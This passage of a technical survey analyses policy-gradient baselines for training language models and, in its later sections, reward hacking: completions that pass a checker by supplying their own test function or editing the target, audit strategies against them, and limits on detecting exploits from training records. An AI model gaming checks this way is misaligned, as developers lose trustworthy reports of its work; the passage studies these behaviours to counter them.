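4. Subtract the stored estimate from the reward to get the advantage, $R-\hat v$.
5. Update the estimate with the new result.
6. Subtract the batch's mean advantage, divide by the batch's standard deviation, and update the policy with PPO's clipping.

Suppose the stored rate is 0.6. Before the last step, a correct new completion has an advantage of +0.4 and an incorrect one has −0.6. If the true success rate is also 0.6, the advantages average to zero over many completions. GRPO gives each completion an advantage of 0 when all eight completions of a prompt are correct.

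SPO stores $\hat v$ as running counts of successes and failures, which start with a total of 8. In the example, the counts start at 4.8 and 3.2. Before adding each new result, SPO multiplies both counts by a factor between 0.875 and 0.96, using a smaller factor when the policy has changed more since the last attempt at the prompt. With a factor of 0.875 and a correct completion, the counts become 5.2 and 2.8, and the estimate rises from 0.6 to 0.65.

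The advantage uses the estimate from before this update, so the baseline does not depend on the completion it applies to, and an outdated estimate adds noise but no bias. For example, if the true rate has risen to 0.8 while the stored rate is still 0.6, the mean squared advantage is 0.20 instead of 0.16. With a steady success rate and a factor of 0.875, the variance of the error in $\hat v$ is one fifteenth of the reward's variance, the same as for the baseline in an RLOO group of 16.

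SPO's average update therefore still follows the success rate on each prompt, but its sampling changes how much influence each prompt has. It samples prompts in proportion to $\sqrt{\hat v(1-\hat v)}+0.05$, so it draws a prompt with an estimated success rate of 5 percent about half as often as one at 50 percent. SPO thus favors the easier prompt, whereas GRPO with groups of eight gives the harder prompt 1.33 times the weight of the easier one.

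Storing a value estimate helps little on a prompt the policy has never solved. If all eight initial attempts failed, the estimate $\hat v$ is 0, so every later failure has an advantage of 0, apart from the small shift when SPO subtracts the batch mean. The first success would have an advantage of +1.

Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B to solve competition maths problems with the help of a Python interpreter. Both methods used 2,048 completions per step, from 256 prompts with GRPO and 2,048 with SPO. The scores are averages over five competition benchmarks, with 32 attempts per problem:

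| Training | Accuracy of single answers | Accuracy of the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 | 57.1 |
| GRPO | 55.7 | 60.4 |
| SPO | 56.0 | 63.8 |

The two methods' single answers were about equally accurate, but SPO's majority answers were better on all five benchmarks. This suggests that SPO spreads its correct answers over more problems. The experiment changed the baseline, the number of prompts per batch and the choice of prompts together, so the results don't isolate the effect of any one of them. In smaller runs, removing the stored estimate severely reduced accuracy, and skipping the initial eight samples made early training unstable and the final result worse.

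SPO's main drawback is the computation needed to generate those samples, although several runs can share them. Its advantage is that it can use each completion without waiting for the rest of a group. In a simulation of long tool-using tasks, SPO collected 24 completions in 112 seconds, compared with 486 seconds for a group-based method. It did so by starting 48 and keeping the first 24 to finish, which in real training would favour tasks and answers that finish quickly.

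A record of past results can also guide how the policy samples. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses one to adjust the sampling temperature, which controls how readily the policy picks unlikely tokens, so that prompts with unanimous results produce differing answers again. Other methods predict a prompt's success rate from the model's hidden states instead of storing it.

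### Comparing with the rest of the batch

In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) take the baseline from all the prompts in a batch. Their basic method subtracts the batch's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. It can work with a single completion per prompt and needs no stored estimates.

Suppose the batch mean is 0.5. Before the division, every correct completion gets +0.5 and every incorrect one gets −0.5. The update therefore makes completions more likely in an all-correct group on an easy prompt and less likely in an all-wrong group on a hard prompt. If the baseline were each prompt's own success rate, a correct answer would get +0.05 on a prompt with a 95 percent success rate and +0.95 on one with a 5 percent success rate. The batch-wide baseline gives both answers +0.5, so the advantage partly reflects how hard the prompt is.

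Using the batch mean as the baseline leaves the average gradient direction unchanged, because the batch mean barely depends on any one completion, but it adds noise. For the prompt with a 95 percent success rate, the mean squared advantage is 0.25, compared with 0.0475 when the baseline is the prompt's own success rate. The shrinkage baseline of Zeng and colleagues, which mixes in only part of the batch mean, also gives completions in unanimous groups a non-zero advantage.

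A second version of REINFORCE++ subtracts the group mean and then divides by the batch's standard deviation. This avoids GRPO's uneven weighting of prompts, but samples in unanimous groups again get zero advantage.

A standardised advantage in a group of eight never exceeds 2.65, so GRPO's advantages cannot explode when the rewards in a group are nearly equal, contrary to what Hu and colleagues argue. They also report that the basic method works better with rewards of 1 and −1 than with 1 and 0. Batch normalisation turns both scales into the same advantages, so the choice can matter only through the KL penalty, which this method subtracts from the reward before normalising.

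When training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from human feedback, the basic method with one sample per prompt scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark. GRPO with four samples scored 46.8 and RLOO 44.6. Group comparisons seem to have added little in this setting.

A test with only 30 training problems, from AIME 2024, showed a sharper contrast. GRPO reached 95 percent on those problems but 0 on AIME 2025, while REINFORCE++ reached 71 percent and 2.5 percent. With 16 attempts per problem, REINFORCE++ solved 40 percent of the AIME 2025 problems at least once, compared with 0.4 percent for GRPO. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to batch-wide normalisation. But REINFORCE++ had also learned less of the training set, so a fairer test would compare the models at equal training accuracy.

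The version with a group mean did best when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to use Python for maths. It averaged 24.1 percent on five benchmarks, against 22.6 for GRPO and 21.9 for PPO. About 70 percent of its lead over GRPO came from AIME 2025. Since this version gives zero advantage to every sample in a unanimous group, its lead is not evidence for or against training on such groups.

### Comparing with a frozen model

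AAPO, the method of Xiong and colleagues, asks a frozen copy of the starting model the same questions. It pairs each completion from the policy with one from the frozen model and adds the difference in their rewards to the standardised advantage:

$$\hat A_i^*=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}+\text{clip}\big(R_i-R_i^{\text{ref}},\,-0.2,\,0.28\big).$$

In an all-correct group the first term is zero, but a completion still gets +0.28 if the frozen model's attempt failed. In an all-wrong group, a completion gets −0.2 if the frozen model's attempt succeeded. When both models get the same reward, the second term is also zero, so AAPO doesn't eliminate zero advantages, as Xiong and colleagues acknowledge.

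With rewards of 1 and 0, the method's effect on the average update is easy to calculate. If the frozen model's success rate is $q$, the second term averages $0.28(1-q)$ for a correct completion and $-0.2q$ for an incorrect one. It therefore adds

$$\big[0.28(1-q)+0.2q\big]\nabla_\theta p=(0.28-0.08q)\,\nabla_\theta p.$$

This is a plain policy gradient update, roughly 8 to 15 percent the size of GRPO's average update with groups of eight. The average update on a prompt still follows the prompt's success rate.

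The reported gains are larger than this would suggest. On five maths benchmarks, AAPO raised average accuracy over GRPO from 8.0 to 11.5 percent for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and from 14.2 to 18.8 percent for a 3-billion-parameter one. But AAPO also drops GRPO's probability ratios and clipping, so GPG, which drops them too, is a closer comparison. AAPO scored 1.1 to 4.9 points higher than GPG across four models. These scores come from a single attempt at each problem, and for the smallest model, three problems on AIME 2024 account for 2.0 points of the 2.5-point lead over GPG.

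Updating the frozen model during training lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 1.4 points, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to smaller differences in reward. The formula gives little reason to expect this, because the added weight falls only from 0.28 to 0.20 even when $q$ rises from 0 to 1. The extra completions lengthened each training step by 46 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 28 percent for a 7-billion-parameter one.

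### Adding a known answer

When every completion is wrong, a developer who knows the right answer can add it to the group. *EmoGavel* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for a task in which the model chooses which of two descriptions better captures the emotional state of a person in a video. If all four sampled choices are wrong, the algorithm adds the correct label as a fifth. It gives each wrong choice an advantage of $-u$ and the correct label $+u$, where $u$ is one minus the model's probability for the correct label.

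When the correct label has a probability of 0.1, for example, 66 percent of groups contain only wrong choices. Each wrong choice then gets −0.9 and the added label gets +0.9. Adding the label takes little extra computation because the labels are short and the model only needs to compute their probabilities.

When the only possible outputs are two labels, any probability taken from the wrong label goes to the right one, so the success rate still rises. But for a maths problem, adding a written reference solution that the policy didn't sample amounts to supervised fine-tuning on that text. Training then favours that solution over other correct ones, although the success rate counts them all equally.

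Huang and colleagues tested the rescue on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that handles video and sound. They used F1 scores out of 100 to measure how well the model matched human preferences and detected errors inserted into descriptions. In their full method, the rescue raised the preference score from 78.9 to 79.8 and the error-detection score from 85.6 to 88.2. Without the part of the method that rewards explanations only when the choice is right, the gains were 0.7 and 0.6 points.

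### Using the model's uncertainty about its tokens

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, use no record, reference or other prompt. Their method, RL-ZVP, rewards all-correct groups and penalises all-wrong ones directly, with weights that depend on each token's entropy. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as it spreads probability over more options. With $H_{i,t}$ for the entropy at token $t$ of completion $i$, the advantage is

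$$\hat A_{i,t}=\begin{cases}\alpha H_{i,t}&\text{if all completions are correct,}\\-\alpha\big(\max_k H_{i,k}-H_{i,t}\big)&\text{if all are wrong.}\end{cases}$$

Groups with both correct and wrong completions keep GRPO's advantages. In an all-correct group, with the preferred $\alpha$ of 0.1, a token with an entropy of 2 gets an advantage of +0.2, and a token with an entropy of 0 gets 0. In an all-wrong group, if the highest entropy in a completion is 2, the token with that entropy gets 0, and a token with an entropy of 0 gets −0.2. The aim is to reinforce successful decisions at branching points and to keep those branches available after a failure.

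The method needs no extra completions, but it introduces a new objective. It can penalize two equally wrong completions differently because the model's uncertainty was higher when generating one of them, so the average update need not follow the gradient of the success rate.

Le and colleagues compared average accuracy on six maths benchmarks. The runs with dynamic sampling made as many updates as the others, which took 2.5 times as many completions as RL-ZVP for the smaller Qwen model and 5.3 times as many for the larger:

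| Model and training set | GRPO | Dynamic sampling | RL-ZVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 31.1 | 32.9 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO-Math | 49.9 | 49.6 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B, MATH | 23.0 | 24.0 | 24.2 |

The large gain for Qwen3-8B came in a run where nearly all groups were unanimous at the start, because the model solved only about 2 percent of the problems. For most benchmarks, however, Le and colleagues pick the checkpoint that scores best on the benchmark itself, which inflates the scores of all the methods. Their tests of $\alpha$ on the smallest model also show that the scores are noisy. An $\alpha$ of 0.001, which barely changes the training, beat GRPO by a point on three benchmarks, while 0.05 gave no gain. The 3.1-point gain at 0.1 is larger than this noise, but part of it may be luck.

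Yu and colleagues provide some support for focusing on high-entropy tokens. Replacing the 5 percent of tokens with the highest entropy reduced a trained model's accuracy over 3.5 times as much as replacing the 5 percent with the lowest. But a token's entropy does not show whether the model chose well. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) makes this objection to RL-ZVP and proposes a token-level signal intended to track correctness. When both methods trained only on unanimous groups, the new signal gave 3.2 percent better results on average. *EchoRL* uses entropy to choose passages from correct completions for additional supervised training.

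*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compares RL-ZVP with ReLIFT, which fine-tunes the policy on a teacher model's solutions to the hardest questions. On two small Qwen3.5 models, access to correct solutions gave ReLIFT no consistent advantage. It scored about a point higher than RL-ZVP on image tasks but 0.4 to 1.1 points lower on text and video tasks.

### What each source of information contributes

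The methods can give the same result quite different weights. Take a prompt with a success rate of 60 percent, in a batch with a mean reward of 0.4, and suppose the frozen model solves this prompt 30 percent of the time. For RL-ZVP, take a token with an entropy of 0.5 in a completion whose highest entropy is 2. These are the weights before any division by the batch's standard deviation, counting SPO's single completion as a group of one:

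| Outside information | All correct | All wrong | Average update on the prompt | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attempts (SPO) | +0.40 | −0.60 | follows the success rate | eight initial samples per prompt |
| Other prompts (basic REINFORCE++) | +0.60 | −0.40 | follows the success rate | more noise |
| Frozen model (AAPO) | +0.20 on average | −0.06 on average | follows the success rate | a second set of completions |
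| Known answer (EmoGavel) | 0 | −0.40, and +0.40 for the added answer | also imitates the answer | an answer to imitate |
| Token entropy (RL-ZVP) | +0.05 | −0.15 | new objective | a sensitive setting, α |

SPO's penalty depends on how often the policy solves the prompt, so a failure counts for a lot here and would count for little on a prompt the policy rarely solves. The methods differ most on a prompt that neither the policy nor the frozen model has ever solved. SPO and AAPO give failures on such a prompt a weight of about zero, REINFORCE++ still gives −0.40, and RL-ZVP still penalises them. The only correct answer available to reinforce is the known one.

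### Penalties without a better answer

A penalty takes probability away from the sampled answers, but an all-wrong group doesn't show which answers should receive it. For example, a policy might have one adjustable score for each of three answers. A and B are wrong, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.39, and C is correct, with a probability of 0.01. If the policy draws A, a small gradient step against A moves 99.5 percent of the probability A loses to B. If it draws B, the step against B raises A's probability so much that C's falls. Averaged over the two draws, C's probability still rises, as the formula at the start requires, but by about a seventh of the amount it changes after either draw.

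The same problem appears in the signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose an algorithm keeps GRPO's advantages for mixed groups and assigns an advantage of +1 or −1 to each completion in a unanimous group. For a prompt with a 5 percent success rate and groups of eight, this makes the average update 28 percent larger. But about three times as many groups now contribute noise, which raises the noise by 72 percent if the gradients of different completions are independent and have equal variance. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls by about a quarter.

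Le and colleagues tried several such rules on Qwen3-1.7B. The accuracies are averages over three maths benchmarks:

| Treatment of unanimous groups | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Zero advantage (GRPO) | 46.8 |
| +1 if all correct, −1 if all wrong | 46.9 |
| Entropy weights, with the heaviest penalties on uncertain tokens | 46.6 |
| RL-ZVP, all-wrong groups only | 47.3 |
| RL-ZVP, all-correct groups only | 47.8 |
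| Full RL-ZVP | 49.9 |

Neither plain rewards and penalties nor heavy penalties on uncertain tokens did better than ignoring these groups. RL-ZVP's heaviest penalties fall on tokens with almost no entropy, but they can barely change these tokens because a token with almost no entropy has a probability close to 1, where its log-probability gradient is close to zero. Larger penalties and rewards reduced accuracy to 44.3 with $\alpha$ at 1 and to 40.0 with $\alpha$ at 10.

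Hu and colleagues recommend caution for a similar reason. They warn that in tasks with many rounds of tool use, a large share of the attempts may be useless, and training on these can become unstable. For such tasks they advise subtracting the group mean, which returns the weight of every all-wrong group to zero.

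## What the model is and is not told about reward

RLOO and GRPO weight each completion only by how its reward compares with those of other completions for the same prompt, so many different reward schemes lead to exactly the same training. This limits what a penalty can achieve, affects how a loophole in a checker spreads, and bears on a dispute about whether trained models come to pursue reward itself.

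### Reward schemes that give the same update

Suppose a developer adds a constant $c$ to the reward of every completion for one prompt. The baseline rises by the same amount, so the advantage stays the same:

$$(R_i+c)-(b_i+c)=R_i-b_i.$$

Adding a constant to every reward in a group also leaves σ unchanged. RLOO and GRPO therefore treat rewards of 1 and 0 exactly like rewards of −4 and −5, even if the constant differs between prompts.

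Multiplying a prompt's rewards by a positive number $a$ makes RLOO's advantages $a$ times as large. In GRPO the factor cancels, apart from the small constant that some implementations add to σ:

$$\frac{aR_i-a\mu}{a\sigma}=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Groups of two show the difference most clearly:

| Rewards | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 1.0 | −0.1 and +0.1 | −1 and +1 |
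| 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |

In a group of two completions, GRPO's advantages depend only on which completion did better. In larger groups they also depend on the relative spacing of the rewards. Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, while rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1 give −1.41, 0.59 and 0.82. When every reward is 0 or 1, the spacing depends only on the number of successes. In a group of eight, a single success gets an advantage of 2.65, but if there are seven successes, each gets 0.38. The size of an advantage therefore reflects how rare the result was in its group. A prompt affects training more often if its completions often get different rewards.

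An exact critic would also remove a prompt's average reward, because its prediction would include any constant added to the rewards. Such a constant doesn't change the average update even without a baseline, by the proof near the start. A group baseline cancels the constant exactly in every group, whereas a learned critic takes time to adjust to a new constant, and its updates are noisier until it does.

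AdamW also cancels a change of scale, as Fontana and colleagues proved for losses without a KL penalty, but only if the same factor applies to the whole batch. If a developer multiplies rewards by ten only for medical questions, RLOO gives those questions ten times the weight, and AdamW preserves the imbalance. GRPO cancels the factor for each prompt separately, so the developer would have to emphasize important prompts another way, such as sampling them more often.

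The training loss doesn't show the level of reward either. Just after sampling, GRPO's reward term is zero whether the policy solves every problem or none, because the advantages in each group sum to zero. In later steps on the same batch, the loss mostly reflects how far the policy has moved. Fontana and colleagues therefore advise against using the loss to track progress.

### Faults that every sample shares

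A penalty affects training only if some completions avoid it. Suppose all eight answers to a question include an invented citation and each loses half a point for it. If two of the answers are otherwise correct, their advantages are 1.732 and those of the other six are −0.577, the same as without the penalty.

This changes when one answer leaves out the citation. If that answer is incorrect, its advantage rises to 0.44, while the other incorrect answers get −0.73. When 99 percent of answers contain the fault, about 8 percent of groups of eight include an answer without it. The average update still discourages the fault, but most groups do nothing to remove it. If the policy always produced the fault, even the exact policy gradient would not discourage it, so a better baseline can't help. The developer has to produce some answers without the fault by other means, such as a different prompt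 or supervised examples.

Large penalties have a side effect within a group. Suppose a model operates a computer, and three of its eight attempts succeed, four fail harmlessly and one deletes the user's files. The table compares GRPO's advantages when the deletion earns the same reward as any other failure with those when it earns −10:

| Attempt | Deletion earns 0 | Deletion earns −10 |
|---|---|---|
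| Success | 1.29 | 0.54 |
| Harmless failure | −0.77 | 0.25 |
| Deletion | −0.77 | −2.62 |

With the penalty, the update strongly discourages the deletion but also makes the harmless failures more likely, because they scored above the group's average. The deletion accounts for most of σ, which shrinks the difference between success and harmless failure from 2.07 to 0.29. RLOO would make the harmless failures more likely too, but would keep the difference between them and the successes at about its usual size.

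### Several correct answers

A problem often has more than one valid solution, and a reward of 1 for each does not specify how often the policy should use each one. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that a policy that always gives the same correct solution earns the same expected reward as one that varies among many. They argue that training nevertheless favours the solutions the policy already gives most often.

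A policy with one adjustable score for each of three answers shows how. Answers A and B both pass the checker and start with probabilities of 10 and 5 percent. The third answer fails. The table follows the average policy-gradient update in very small steps:

| Pass rate | Probability of A | Probability of B | A relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 5% | 2 |
| 50% | 38% | 12% | 3.2 |
| 70% | 57% | 13% | 4.2 |
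| 95% | 86% | 9% | 10 |
| 99% | 95% | 4% | 22 |

A's lead grows even though A and B always earn the same reward. The policy samples A more often, so the updates raise A's score more. Dividing by σ changes the speed of training but not the path the probabilities take, at least in large groups. The growing lead comes from how the policy turns scores into probabilities. An update that multiplied the probabilities of A and B by the same factor would also raise the pass rate, but it would keep A twice as likely as B.

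Random sampling can create such a lead where none existed. In a similar simulation, Lochab and colleagues started all the correct answers at the same probability, and training settled on whichever one happened to come up more often. An answer whose probability falls far below $1/G$ is missing from most groups, so it rarely gets direct reinforcement.

Their remedy, UCPO, keeps the total advantage of the correct completions in a group but gives a larger share to those the policy is less likely to write. They trained three models on about 10,000 competition problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table compares the accuracy of single answers with the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts:

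| Model | Single answer, GRPO | Single answer, UCPO | 64 attempts, GRPO | 64 attempts, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

UCPO's correct solutions also shared fewer equations. The results support the idea that plain GRPO loses variety it could keep, but they don't show that evenly spread solutions are the best target. With 64 attempts, UCPO beat the best of five other methods for preserving variety by less than a point on every model, and some of those methods simply reward uncertainty.

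### Loopholes in the checker

A checker can accept a wrong answer, and training then treats it like a right one. Suppose answer A in the table above is an exploit that passes the tests without solving the problem, and B is an honest solution. A developer who saw only the reward would see the pass rate rise throughout training, even though the share of honest solutions rises only from 5 to 13 percent and then falls to 4.

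Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a general condition for this kind of change. Write $\bar s_H$, $\bar s_G$ and $\bar s_N$ for the average log-probability gradients of exploits, correct answers and rejected answers, and $q$ for the share of exploits among the accepted answers. When training follows the exact gradient of the pass rate, $q$ grows if

$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert\bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

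The first term is positive if making correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones raises the probability of exploits even more. The second is never negative and grows with $q$, so exploits can become more common partly because they are already common. In the three-answer policy, the first term is −1 and the second is $2q$, so the exploit's share of accepted answers grows whenever it is above one half. In a language model, an exploit could probably spread from a much smaller share, because the same trick may work on every problem and be reinforced by each prompt, while honest solutions differ from problem to problem.

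The push towards an exploit also depends on how the rest of the group scores. If one completion in a group of eight uses a loophole to pass and the other seven fail, its standardised advantage is 2.65. If three honest solutions also pass, its advantage is 1. If all eight completions use the loophole, every advantage is zero, so the group produces no push towards the exploit or back towards honest solutions. Repairing the checker at that point may not help, because all eight completions then score 0 instead of 1, and the advantages remain zero until the policy samples a completion that scores higher.

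Training cannot reinforce behaviour that the policy never samples, whether that behaviour is an exploit or an honest solution. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, notes that a policy too weak to produce an exploit cannot learn to use it. It also cites an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking even after priming, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

### Experiments with exploits and audits

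Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied exploits under GRPO in two programming tasks where a stricter check was available but too resource-intensive to run on every completion. In the first, Qwen3-4B solves LeetCode problems and can supply its own test function for the grader to run, so a program can pass without solving the problem. In the second, Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-3B has to combine given numbers to reach a target and can cheat by changing the target in its own solution file. In both tasks, about a quarter of the completions were exploits at the start of the experiments, which ran for 40 training steps.

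The question was which passing completions to audit with the strict check, and what reward to give an exploit that an audit catches. Scoring it as a failure, the obvious choice, can remove the push towards the exploit without adding any push against it. For example, if a group of 16 contains four exploits and twelve failures, and an audit catches all four exploits and gives them the failure reward, every completion has the same reward and the group has no effect.

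Li and colleagues instead place the exploit as far below the failure reward as a pass lies above it. On a scale where a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, a caught exploit earns −1:

| Reward for a caught exploit | Advantage of the four exploits | Advantage of the twelve failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no audit) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1.68 | +0.56 |

When audits are limited, the groups with the fewest passing completions are checked first, because an exploit that passes in one of these groups gets the largest advantage. On LeetCode, the budget was a third of all passing completions. Auditing these groups first brought the exploit rate close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Auditing groups in random order left it at 36 to 52 percent over the last ten steps. Choosing single completions at random, with the same penalty and budget rule, left it at 46 to 56 percent.

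A calculation helps explain why random audits failed. If a third of exploits earn −1 and the rest earn 1, the average exploit earns about 0.33, which is still better than an honest failure. At this penalty, random audits would have to catch about half of exploits before cheating lost its advantage. Targeted audits put cheating at a disadvantage in the groups where it would otherwise be reinforced most. They also needed about half as many total strict checks, because fewer completions passed once the exploits disappeared.

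Another approach is to penalize caught exploits so heavily that the average reward matches what a full audit would give. In Countdown-Code, where passes earn 1.2 and failures 0.2, a caught exploit received −5.94. This penalty reduced the number of exploits, but accuracy on new problems ended 6 to 12 points lower than with targeted audits. Dividing by σ is one likely reason. As in the file-deletion example, one extreme penalty gives every other completion in the group a small positive advantage, including any exploits the audit missed.

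The experiments give good support for the predicted effect of group comparison. Li and colleagues calculated the sign of the exploits' total advantage from the starting state of each run, and it correctly predicted whether cheating would decline in 33 of 39 runs. However, both models are small, and they assumed the strict check was reliable. A larger total push against exploits also did not always improve training.

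Language-model graders have loopholes too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its grader reached its best score on HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark, at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of that improvement on the benchmark, although the scores from its grader had risen sharply over training. With a stronger grader, the benchmark score kept improving until the end of training.

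Audits add information that the rewards lack. Moya and colleagues prove that a complete training record, including every completion, reward and gradient, has the same distribution whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are exploits, so no monitor can reliably detect exploits from the record alone. The proof allows any rule, however strange, about which accepted answers are correct. A programmer who reads the completions also knows that a solution should not replace its own tests. That knowledge is not in the record, so the result does not rule out catching exploits by reading.

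### Training on random rewards

Random rewards offer a simple test of what the updates respond to. If a coin toss decides each reward, the reward is independent of the completion, and the average policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[R\,s]=\mathbb{E}[R]\,\mathbb{E}[s]=0.$$

GRPO's average update is also zero before clipping, even with the division by σ. The coin gives every completion in a group the same chance of reward, and the group's advantages sum to zero, so each completion has an average advantage of zero. Individual updates still change the weights because some completions are rewarded by chance, but across many runs these changes should not favour any particular behaviour.

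Yet Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found large gains. (This is not the Shao who led *DeepSeekMath*.) They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and several kinds of reward, then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its accuracy before training was 49.4 percent:

| Completions that earn a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
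| Answers that match a known wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of all completions, at random | 21.4 |
| Any completion with an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Much of the gain came from a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65 percent of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. Those solutions were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the rest. Random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6 percent. Making the untrained model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points, so it already had the knowledge behind most of the gain.

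Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random rewards. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewards unrelated to correctness helped much less on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model's training data. On that test, every alternative to rewarding correct answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

### Which part of the algorithm to blame

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping. Once a token's probability passes the upper clipping limit, rewards can no longer raise it but penalties can still lower it, so random rewards lower it on average. Rare tokens can easily pass this limit and very likely tokens never do, so training favours what the model already tends to write. Rewarding more correct answers than wrong ones by luck cannot explain the gains, because if most of the rewarded completions are correct, so are most of the penalised ones.

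Shao and colleagues' runs without clipping did not reproduce the gain within 650 steps, although other random seeds led to large changes in both directions. They left the exact mechanism open in the 2025 version of their paper and proposed clipping as the explanation in a February 2026 revision.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested whether the algorithm mattered by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with four methods. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and with REBEL, a method that approximates the natural policy gradient. It changed considerably with PPO and GRPO, and GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. They also built a two-armed bandit, a problem with two possible actions, in which both actions had the same average reward. GRPO drifted towards the action that was more likely at the start, but plain REINFORCE did not. They attribute these effects to shortcuts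 in PPO and GRPO, such as clipping and normalisation. The symmetry argument above suggests that clipping is the more likely cause, because dividing by σ alone leaves the average push at zero.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected only about 0.1 percent of tokens. Training without clipping often improved accuracy on MATH-500, and training with it sometimes reduced accuracy. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio does not rule out a meaningful effect from clipping, because random pushes partly cancel over time while a steady bias adds up. A bias one seventeenth the size of the noise at each step could match the accumulated noise after about 300 steps. The runs without clipping are stronger evidence that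 a model can improve without this bias.

Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. They measure the damage as the total advantage that correct answers lose when random rewards replace accurate ones. If $n$ of $G$ completions are correct, this loss averages $n(G-n)/G$. With 16 completions, the average loss is 4 when eight are correct and 3 when twelve are. But it is also 3 when only four are correct, so it does not separate strong models from weak ones. The average loss also equals the entire advantage that accurate rewards would have given correct answers. The calculation helps explain why training fluctuates less when accuracy is high, but not why accuracy should rise.

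Another possible cause is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to it. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60 percent of each, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. However, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that rewards unrelated to correctness can work without contamination if the model is already good at the task.

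Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, isolated the role of the starting model. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when training had moved on to more carefully chosen data. Both learned from exactly the same stored completions with the same random rewards. Each row of the table summarises 16 runs on newly generated arithmetic problems:

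| Source of the completions | Checkpoint in training | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same data, so the quality of the completions cannot fully explain the gains. The large gains in the best runs are partly due to luck, and the mean gains are much smaller. Random changes to the model's weights can produce a positive mean gain even if the changes themselves average to zero. A model that starts at 13.5 percent accuracy can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain many more, so random changes can raise average accuracy if some of them bring out an ability the model already has.

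Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without it, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. This supports their view that random updates can strengthen abilities that the prompt already brings out.

The cause of the gains is still unsettled, and several of these explanations may be partly right. Higher accuracy after training doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the reward. Training with random rewards as a control would help developers see how much the real reward contributed.

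### Whether reward becomes a goal

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes a system's behaviour during training without necessarily becoming the system's goal. Other researchers hold that a capable model can infer from context that it is being graded and try to get a high grade.

The formulas support part of Turner's argument. In ordinary training, reward determines only how strongly an update reinforces each completion, and it does not appear in the text the model reads. Suppose one policy tries to solve problems and another tries to satisfy the checker, but both write the same completions. They get the same advantages, so we cannot tell from a high reward which policy training has produced. In the experiments with coin-toss rewards, Qwen's use of Python rose to 95.6 percent, so a behaviour can spread during reinforcement learning even when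 it does not increase reward.

A model trained on relative rewards can still pursue reward. An agent that maximises expected reward makes the same choices if someone adds a constant to every reward or multiplies them all by a positive number. For example, a gambler who cares only about average winnings picks the same bet whether the prizes are 0 and 1 dollars or 100 and 101. The model does not choose its prompts, so adding a different constant for each prompt would not change its best answers either. We would therefore expect a reward-seeking model to be as indifferent to the level of reward as a model with other aims. This indifference isn't specific to group baselines, since an exact critic also removes the level.

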